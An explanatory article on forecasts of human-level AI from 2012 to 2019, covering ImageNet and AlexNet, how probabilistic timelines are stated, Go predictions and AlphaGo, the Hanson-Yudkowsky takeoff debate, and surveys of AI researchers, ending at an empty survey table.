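# Forecasts of human-level AI at the start of the deep learning revolution, 2012 to 2019

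## What deep learning changed in 2012, and how arrival dates are stated

Forecasts of human-level AI are statements about when machines will match people at most or all intellectual work. They are nearly as old as the field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No such machines existed by 1985, and many researchers grew wary of naming dates. Interest in the question revived after 2012, when a method called deep learning began to outperform other methods at recognising images and speech. Over the next seven years, researchers, company founders, public figures, government panels and writers on AI safety publicly predicted dates ranging from the 2020s to beyond 2100.

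### Neural networks and the ImageNet contest

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each unit sends a number to units in the next layer, scaled by the strength (the "weight") of the connection between them, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a high score for "cat" and a low one for "lorry". Programmers train the network on labelled pictures instead of writing a description of a cat. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes the result as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as pixels to labels, speech sounds to words, or, in one game-playing system, pixels to joystick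 positions. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers between the first and the last.

Neural networks had a poor reputation for decades. According to MIT Technology Review, enthusiasts in the 1950s hailed the earliest one, the Perceptron, as a first step toward human-level machine intelligence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that two-layer networks like it could perform only very basic functions. Networks with more layers could in theory do far more, but nobody knew how to train them, and most researchers gave up. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the holdouts, showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train deeper networks. The approach took another quarter of a century to become popular, which Marcus attributes partly to growth in computing power and data.

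Much of the data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that paid online workers had sorted into categories. It contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, which had about 1.2 million images according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Every team trained its program on the same pictures and tested it on others whose labels the organisers withheld. The usual measure was the top-5 error. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and it made an error if none of them was correct.

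In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a network with 60 million adjustable weights, later known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky had trained it on a computer with two graphics cards, which were built for video games but also do a network's arithmetic quickly. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, about 37% lower than the 26.2% of the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using older techniques. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but Russakovsky and colleagues report that this figure belongs to entries the Toronto team had trained on extra ImageNet pictures.

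The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8%, so the best of the older methods had made no visible progress by 2012, though the comparison is rough because the categories changed somewhat between contests. The winning error then fell quickly, to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest.

Machines passed people somewhere along that line, but the human benchmark came from only two people, tested by Russakovsky and colleagues. One practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. "Human level" on this test could therefore mean an error rate anywhere from 5% to 12%, depending on the person and how long they had practised. The first annotator and GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, also made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the annotator's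 errors came from fine distinctions such as breeds of dog. GoogLeNet failed on small or thin objects, sketches and toys, which gave the annotator no trouble.

In 2014 the contest's organisers predicted that people would soon beat the best programs only with "significant effort, expertise, and time". The winning error rate in 2015 confirmed this. But the forecast covered only about a year and one task with a fixed score. AlexNet and its successors in the contest were narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small family of tasks, and their falling error rate in naming photographs cannot be converted into a measure of progress on everything else people do.

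### Money, people and the first press reports

Researchers in the field switched to deep networks almost at once. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep networks. University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* claims more broadly that very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. The university has an interest in promoting its own researchers' work, but the contest's entry lists show much the same shift in image recognition.

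Companies then invested in deep learning. The three Toronto researchers had formed a firm, DNNresearch, in 2012, and the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced its sale on 12 March 2013. The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) described a three-man team, all of whom would work for Google while continuing their research at the university. Neither side disclosed the price. Google was in effect buying the researchers' expertise. At the start of 2018, Marcus wrote that corporations had put billions of dollars into the fight for deep learning talent.

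The result also appealed to forecasters. The training method was a quarter of a century old, but the supply of labelled data and computing power had grown since then, and both could be expected to keep growing. Optimists could extrapolate from that growth, but they could not know from it how far the extrapolation would hold.

John Markoff's front-page report in the New York Times, "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs", introduced general readers to deep learning on 23 November 2012. IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, records that Markoff cited Yann LeCun of New York University and mentioned Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford, all three prominent in later arguments about timelines. The report apparently centred on a contest for software that picks out promising drug molecules, rather than on ImageNet,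 according to Mind Hacks' *Advances in artificial intelligence deep learning* (2012), a blog post published two days later. Hinton's team had entered the contest late, without a large database of prior knowledge, and won easily. The blogger thought the report conveyed what the method meant for applications but not how it worked, and added examples such as Siri and Google Maps.

Marcus published his doubts in the New Yorker on the same day as that post, 25 November 2012, and reprinted the core of them in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He wrote that deep learning was important work with immediate practical uses, but "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He said it lacked ways to represent causal relationships, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, was likely to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling", and had no obvious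 way to draw logical inferences. He argued that the most powerful systems used it as one component among many.

Marcus's later descriptions of that article are a little stronger than the passage. In January 2018 he wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, much as he had anticipated in 2012. The reprinted passage lists missing abilities and forecasts difficulty with some of them, but it does not predict a halt. Large neural networks trained on text now handle some of what was on the list, including questions about siblings and much ordinary inference, without a separate logic component. Whether they represent causes in the sense he meant is still disputed.

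Neither the passage that Marcus reprinted nor Mind Hacks' account of the Times report includes a year for human-level AI. The disagreement in November 2012 was about what the method could do. Many forecasts with dates appeared over the following years, and most of them refer to one or more of these events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| March 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch |
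| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to pursue general AI |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, defeats the champion Lee Sedol |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a network that continues a text by predicting the next word |
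| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3, a network of the same kind with over a hundred times as many weights |

### One date, a range, or a distribution

In this field, a timeline is a belief about when human-level AI will arrive. The least precise way to state one is as a single year. Someone who says "2040" may mean that 2040 is the most likely year, that there is a 50% chance of arrival by then, or that they would be surprised if it took longer. A range such as "twenty to fifty years" is better only if the speaker gives the probability that the true date falls within it.

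More careful forecasts attach probabilities to dates. The 50% date is the year by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 10% and 90% dates are the years by which they put the chance of arrival at 10% and 90%. Together, these dates roughly outline the forecaster's probability distribution, which describes how likely they think arrival is in each possible year.

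An invented example shows what a single date hides. Suppose that a forecaster in 2015 believes the following.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 30% | 40% |
| 2040 | 10% | 50% |
| 2050 | 10% | 60% |
| 2065 | 10% | 70% |
| 2080 | 10% | 80% |
| 2120 | 10% | 90% |
| 2200 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2030. The 50% date, when the running total of probability reaches half, is 2040. The mean, which is the average of all the years weighted by probability, is 2067. A journalist could report any of the three as this person's forecast, and readers would think the dates came from three different people.

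The long tail of late dates causes the spread. If the forecaster moves the last 10% of the probability from 2200 to 2500, the mean rises thirty years, to 2097, but the most likely year and the 50% date don't change. The remote future, which people know least about, hardly affects the 50% date, so it is a good date to quote.

Some forecasters also think that human-level AI may never arrive, and their forecasts then have no mean date. Suppose that the last two rows, 20% in total, stand for "never". The 50% date is still 2040. But if the question asks for a date *assuming that it arrives at some point*, only the other 80% counts, half of that is 40%, and the answer becomes 2030, ten years earlier. Such conditions are common ("if there is no global catastrophe", "if scientific progress continues"), and people tend to omit them when they repeat the number.

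If 2025 passes without human-level AI, our forecaster has not made a mistake, because a well-judged 10% date should pass uneventfully nine times out of ten. But the forecaster must now drop the 10% assigned to arrival by 2025 and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%, which moves the 50% date from 2040 to 2050 even if there has been no other news. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether a person's 10% events happen about a tenth of the time, and almost nobody makes that many forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI.

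### What is supposed to arrive

Forecasters often give dates for different events. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system able to do the range of intellectual work a person can do, but definitions vary. Marcus, for instance, defines it as the point at which machines show human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems, which tests adaptability but does not specify how many jobs such a machine could do. "Human-level AI" is a looser term that serves as a common name for what all these forecasts are about.

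The milestone in a forecast matters as much as the date. "Most professions" is an easier milestone than "every task", because a machine that can do every task can also do most professions, while one that can do most professions may fail at the remaining tasks for decades. One person can consistently expect the easier milestone in 2040 and the harder one in 2090, so two researchers who each give one of those dates for the matching milestone may hold the same views. Surveys of AI researchers are easy to misread for this reason, since "high-level machine intelligence" meant something close to the easier milestone in 2012–13 and something close to the harder one in 2016.

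The date also depends on whether the machine must do physical work or only what a person could do at a desk, and whether it must match a typical adult or the best specialist. The choice of person can make a large difference even in naming photographs, where the two ImageNet annotators had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. Wording can also change the date by specifying whether the machine must do the work as cheaply as people do, and whether it is enough that somebody could build such machines or employers must be using them.

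Superintelligence and transformative AI are distinct from human-level AI. Superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, so a forecast date for it should normally be later than one for human-level AI. Some forecasters expect a gap of months and others expect decades. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because it is defined by its consequences, transformative AI could arrive before human-level AI, if narrower systems change the economy enough, or some years after it.

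## Predictions for the game of Go, and AlphaGo's early arrival

Predictions about the board game Go are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI, because everyone had much the same milestone in mind, a program that beats the best human players without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached that milestone in March 2016 by defeating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, years or decades earlier than several well-known predictions. Some writers on AI safety took this as a warning that human-level AI might also come early. How strongly AlphaGo's early success supports that warning depends on why the predictions were wrong.

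### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In 1997, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, Piet Hut told the New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer. Hut was an astrophysicist in Princeton who enjoyed Go, so his remark is weak evidence of what AI researchers expected. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the Times that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to play intelligently, like a person.

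Deep Blue relied on brute-force search. It examined its possible moves, the possible replies, the replies to those and so on, then scored the position at the end of each line of play. Go has far too many lines for this approach. According to the popular science website Big Think, a player has about 35 possible moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means checking about 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. According to a 2002 New York Times article quoted by a user of the forum Slashdot, a Go computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead as Deep Blue could in three seconds.

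The reporter added that faster machines would not be enough, because Go programs were inaccurate as well as slow at judging positions. A chess program can roughly score a position by adding up the pieces on each side. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on the pattern around it.

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who spent most of his career on game-playing programs, based his forecast on that difficulty. In 1968 he bet £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and he won. He later correctly predicted that 1997 would be the first year in which a program beat a reigning world chess champion. For Go, he expected a program of world champion strength in "2035 or thereabouts". That date is his own recollection in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote a month before the Lee match to admit the mistake, though he had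 little reason to invent a prediction that was already failing.

Levy's first reason was the number of possible moves. His second was that strong Go players cannot explain why one position is better than another. They say that a side has "better shape" but can't define or measure it. He reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from experts.

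The mathematician I. J. Good had described a way around that obstacle in 1965. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes his view that a programmer would have to "formalise the principles of good strategy, or to design a learning program", and Levy's argument applies only to the first option.

### Monte Carlo search and Coulom's ten years

After 2006, programmers found a way to judge positions without any theory of good shape. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays a game from the current position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and records who won. One random game provides almost no evidence, but if Black wins 600 of 1,000 such games after one move and 450 of 1,000 after another, the first move is probably better. The program stores these results in a tree of possible moves. In later games, it mostly plays moves that have done well, but still tries a few that it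 has rarely played.

Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published ten years after Deep Blue's victory, reported that a new Go algorithm could already challenge strong human players. Levy's reasoning was somewhat weaker from then on, because Go programs were improving with little help from experts' explanations. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still presented randomness as the technique that might finally let computers master the game.

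The programs could compete with professionals only with a handicap, where the weaker side places extra stones before the game begins. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with four extra stones. In 2013 Crazy Stone, written by the French programmer Rémi Coulom, beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a strong German amateur without a handicap, winning the first game by a point and a half but losing the match.

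Coulom made the best-known Go forecast at a Tokyo tournament, where the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Wired published the interview on 12 May 2014, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan, a grade of playing strength, per year, and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued.

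People later repeated Coulom's hesitant guess with more certainty. Big Think, summarizing the Wired article, reported that experts predicted computer dominance was "at least 10 years out". DeepMind's 2016 paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues), described beating a professional in an even game as "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

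### How AlphaGo combined learning with search

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs and added neural networks, which learned knowledge of the game that programmers had been unable to write down as rules.

AlphaGo began with a policy network, which takes a board position and assigns a probability to each possible move. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. (Levy's article incorrectly gives 300 million.) For each position, the program adjusted the network's weights to make the human expert's move more likely. The finished network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

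Levy's argument failed because a network can learn much of what Go masters know from records of their moves, without anyone having to put it into words. Masters still can't define good shape, but they use their knowledge of it whenever they play.

Imitation alone would have trained the network towards the level of the players in the database. DeepMind therefore copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the weights to favour moves that led to wins. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The self-play games also supplied training data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. This estimate served the same purpose as adding up the pieces in chess.

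During a match, AlphaGo's policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves. When the search reached a new position, the value network estimated who would win, and AlphaGo combined this estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. A much simpler program chose the moves in these quick games. It matched experts' moves only 24.2% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network, according to lecture slides from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago.

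At each point in the tree, the search followed the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of the lines already explored through that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have been explored little. It is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. Suppose two moves both have an average result of 0.50 and the bonus equals P / (1 + N). A move with P = 0.40 and nine visits scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54, while one with P = 0.10 and one visit scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the search looks at the second move next. The policy network can therefore guide the search without ruling out moves that experts rarely play.

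In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games with less thinking time. Silver and Hassabis announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. AlphaGo then played a much stronger opponent in Seoul, Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. It won the first three games but lost the fourth after Lee placed a white stone between two black ones at move 78. The team then looked for the fault, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). AlphaGo won the last game and took the match 4–1.

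### How early it was

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (February 2016), Miles Brundage collected several forecasts less famous than Coulom's and Levy's and asked whether the victory over Fan Hui was as sudden as people claimed. In 2011, the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the improvement of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had said in 2007 that it would take about ten years.

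| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | About 2097, or later |
| David Levy | After 1994, by his own account | About 2035 |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024, if the trend continued |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest |

Hsu and Yamashita missed by about a year, and Bowling was right. The claim that experts expected another decade rests on a few quotations, since nobody chose these seven people as a fair sample and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. Hsu also deserves less credit for coming close, because he favoured chess-style search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo used, would play a significant role in beating the best players.

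Go programs also showed signs of faster progress between Coulom's interview and the Fan Hui match, which gave good reason to doubt his estimate by late 2015. In December 2014, according to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind researchers reported a network that predicted expert moves, and a University of Edinburgh team built one independently. Others then added networks to their own programs. By January 2016, an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached seventh dan on the internet server, and Facebook's Darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach fifth dan.

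Brundage thought the remaining gap was mainly due to a difference in effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on Darkforest. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program had used. On the smallest configuration DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional.

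Coulom and Bostrom may have read the trend correctly and still been wrong about the date, because the trend came from small teams with modest computers. Brundage recalled that game AI experts had agreed a year or so earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. None of the public forecasts seems to have included that possibility. However, Brundage had no comparison of AlphaGo and its rivals on equal hardware, so he could not measure how much of the jump came from better methods.

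The announcement in January was a bigger surprise than the match in March. On 8 March, the day before Lee's first game, forecasts on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 65% and 64% respectively. Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between hardware and rating to the conditions of the match, estimated a rating near Lee's, and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later recalled that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on such questions, had put the chance at around 20%. When a reader showed him the sites' figures, he replied that those covered all participants, not just superforecasters.

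### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the meaning of AlphaGo

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" is their word for a sudden local takeoff, in which a single AI project improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely and Hanson did not. Their debate was about how fast AI would improve and whether one project would pull ahead, but it also affects timelines, because sudden jumps would make the date of human-level AI hard to predict.

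On the day of the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's result was a sign of short timelines, unlike Deep Blue's victory. He saw a break with the trend of at least a decade. He inferred that human intelligence might be less complicated than people supposed, and that current algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations, but he didn't claim that deep learning itself would lead to general AI. He gave no date, but named a similar jump in machine programming as a possible next sign.

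During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) added an argument about the structure of the industry in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He pointed out that DeepMind had overtaken every rival with one big insight, without buying components from the companies that sold Go programs. Its core technology resembled the one it had used to learn dozens of Atari video games. He also thought that AI spends little time near the human level, since a program that improves quickly soon goes from much weaker than the champion to much stronger. A 3–2 result would therefore have surprised him most, and the 4–1 score fits his view. But Lee's win in the fourth game surprised him too. In a correction, he called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs" and allowed that the range in which people can still beat such a machine might be wider than he had thought.

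Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* (2016) that a Go program is like an ordinary product, which a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a great deal with a single innovation. He compared general AI to a nation because it would need competence at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. A nation grows more steadily than a product improves because its growth combines the work of many teams that borrow from one another. AlphaGo could therefore be a big jump for one product without being unusual for software. Hanson asked Yudkowsky's side to compile data on many software projects and show that AI innovations were larger and more general than others.

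That reply depends heavily on the comparison with a nation. Progress should look like economic growth if general ability has to come from thousands of separate skills, but it could look more like AlphaGo's if one learning method can acquire most of them. The match could not settle which was true, since AlphaGo had learned only one game.

### AlphaGo Zero and the second exchange

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the policy and value networks with one network that did both jobs, started it with random weights, and gave it only the rules and the positions of the stones. AlphaGo Zero then improved in a loop:

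1. In each position, the network suggests move probabilities p and estimates the chance of winning, v.
2. A tree search uses these to look ahead and produces better move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move according to π and plays on to the end, which gives the actual result, z.
4. The program adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

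In step 4, the program reduces (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term measures the error in predicting the winner, and the second measures the gap between the network's moves and the search's better moves. The last term penalizes large weights, θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. Hardware alone can't easily be the main explanation for this result, though the chip counts cover only the match itself. Training took far more computing power than the match, and AlphaGo Zero became a prominent example in a 2018 study of how fast training compute was growing.

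Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Human games had been a useful shortcut in 2015, but Go programs did not need them.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence against Hanson. He read Hanson as expecting accumulated human knowledge and a market in specialised components to prevent sudden gains, whereas AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using centuries of Go knowledge. He also stressed how quickly Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to surpassing human players, without any AI improving its own design. Yet he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

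Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He wrote that computer science had produced many such tools, each superhuman at something, and that programmers still solved most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or close to the last. He wrote that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

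The AlphaGo Zero paper includes an experiment relevant to their dispute, though neither man mentioned it. Silver and colleagues changed the network's design but kept the training games the same. Switching to a "residual" network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. Such large gains from two design changes fit Yudkowsky's view that architecture matters. But Microsoft researchers had developed residual networks, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with them, and published the method, so half of the gain came from the kind of borrowing between teams that Hanson described. DeepMind's lead was also brief, as Facebook released a strong program based on the published methods in May 2018.

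In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson later said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind. Large language models, which do many kinds of intellectual work with one fairly simple design, are harder to reconcile with his view than Go was, and they make his "centuries" look much too long. But several companies have built models of similar strength, which does not support Yudkowsky's picture of one small team pulling away. Yudkowsky later wrote that general abilities had needed even less architectural complexity than he had argued. He added that AI might therefore spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence, without the self-improvement he once thought necessary for fast gains.

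### From a closed game to other forecasts

Levy's mistake is the one that applies most readily to forecasts of human-level AI. He gave a sound reason why one method would be slow and treated it as a reason why the result would be slow. People make the same mistake when they argue that machines won't do a job for decades because nobody can write down how people do it. They also have to explain why learning from examples would fail. This objection removes one reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show when machines will be able to do the job.

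Coulom's forecast shows the risk of extrapolating progress at a constant level of effort. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI should say how much money, staff and computing power they are assuming, because a large company can change all of them within a year or two. Extrapolation can also predict progress too early, because a trend that depends on rapidly growing budgets will slow down when the budgets stop growing.

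AlphaGo's early arrival cannot by itself show that forecasters are generally too cautious. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, and it took forty. Levy won his bets on chess because other people had been too optimistic. Judging from Go alone, it might seem sensible to halve the time in every expert forecast, but the chess record would suggest lengthening it.

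Go was also unusually well suited to machine learning. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and a program can generate as many games as its hardware allows. A program that treats patients or runs a business cannot learn from millions of harmless failures in three days. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. That comparison is fair for tasks where self-play is possible, but not for those where a machine has to wait weeks or years to find out whether a decision was good. To separate skill from the amount of practice, AI experts surveyed in 2016 were asked when a program would beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players had.

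Brundage wrote in advance that he would think modern methods were more general if they succeeded through self-play alone or achieved superhuman results in other games. Both happened by the end of 2017. AlphaGo Zero met the first condition, and in December *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. But Brundage had also distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from methods for building general systems. AlphaZero was the first kind, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go.

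Google DeepMind (2026) traces some of its scientific work to AlphaGo, including an "AI co-scientist" in which several AI agents debate hypotheses. The company has an obvious interest in drawing that connection, and the co-scientist also depends on language models, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could learn Go without human examples, but developers went back to using them for broader abilities.

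## Surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI, 2012 to 2019

The well-known forecasts about Go came from a few people who were not chosen as a representative sample. For human-level AI, several teams surveyed whole groups of researchers between 2012 and 2019, and the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. The surveys only weakly support quoting such a date as the field's considered opinion, as people often do, because researchers who answered nearly equivalent questions about the same event gave dates decades apart.

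### Who answered, and about what

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people the questionnaire described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom wanted the answers for *Superintelligence*. The recipients came from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

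The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The term was coined to avoid words that people associate with a particular camp, such as "singularity". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

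The 50% date for all 170 replies was 2040, and people still quote it. But 72 of those replies came from the conferences on general AI, whose participants were committed to building it and gave the earliest 50% date of the four groups. The other three groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050. The 2050 figure better represents the opinion of leading AI researchers, though it comes from only 29 people.

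Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only seven people answered "never", but 28 did for the 90% date. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers for the 90% date falls about three fifths of the way through the dated answers, which is later than the published median of 2075.

People who found the question silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded. The two from the most-cited authors group gave earlier dates than that group's median, but two replies are too few to show whether non-response skewed the results. When respondents picked the approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose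 neural networks, so they were not simply extrapolating from deep learning.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a larger and more uniform sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, soon after the Lee Sedol match, they emailed everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. They left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to reply. Respondents had spent fewer years in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

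Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh suspected that enthusiasts for general AI had made the 2012–13 dates earlier. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he returned to the easier definition and put the same question to robotics experts and to authors from two leading AI conferences that did not specialise in general AI. The two groups gave 50% dates of 2061 and 2065. The enthusiasts' answers can explain only part of the difference from the earlier survey's 2040, because the most-cited authors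 in that survey, a group that did not include the enthusiasts, gave 2050.

Walsh also surveyed readers of The Conversation, a news site with articles by academics, and their 50% date was 2039. He concluded that the public expected too much too soon, but these readers are a poor stand-in for the public. They were mostly graduates, had chosen to take part, and had just read an article about a program beating top poker players.

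In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences when machines could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a collection of narrow systems could do half of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

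The last survey before GPT-3 partly repeated the 2016 one. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted researchers with papers at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, mostly in September and October 2019. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone is easier than "every task" and has no condition about cost.

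The table also includes a March 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. He asked senior researchers who had been named Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence. Where a survey gave its results as a number of years, the table adds that number to the year of the survey. The table omits Martin Ford's 2018 poll because it covered only a few prominent people he interviewed for a book.

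| Survey | Who was asked | Replies | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
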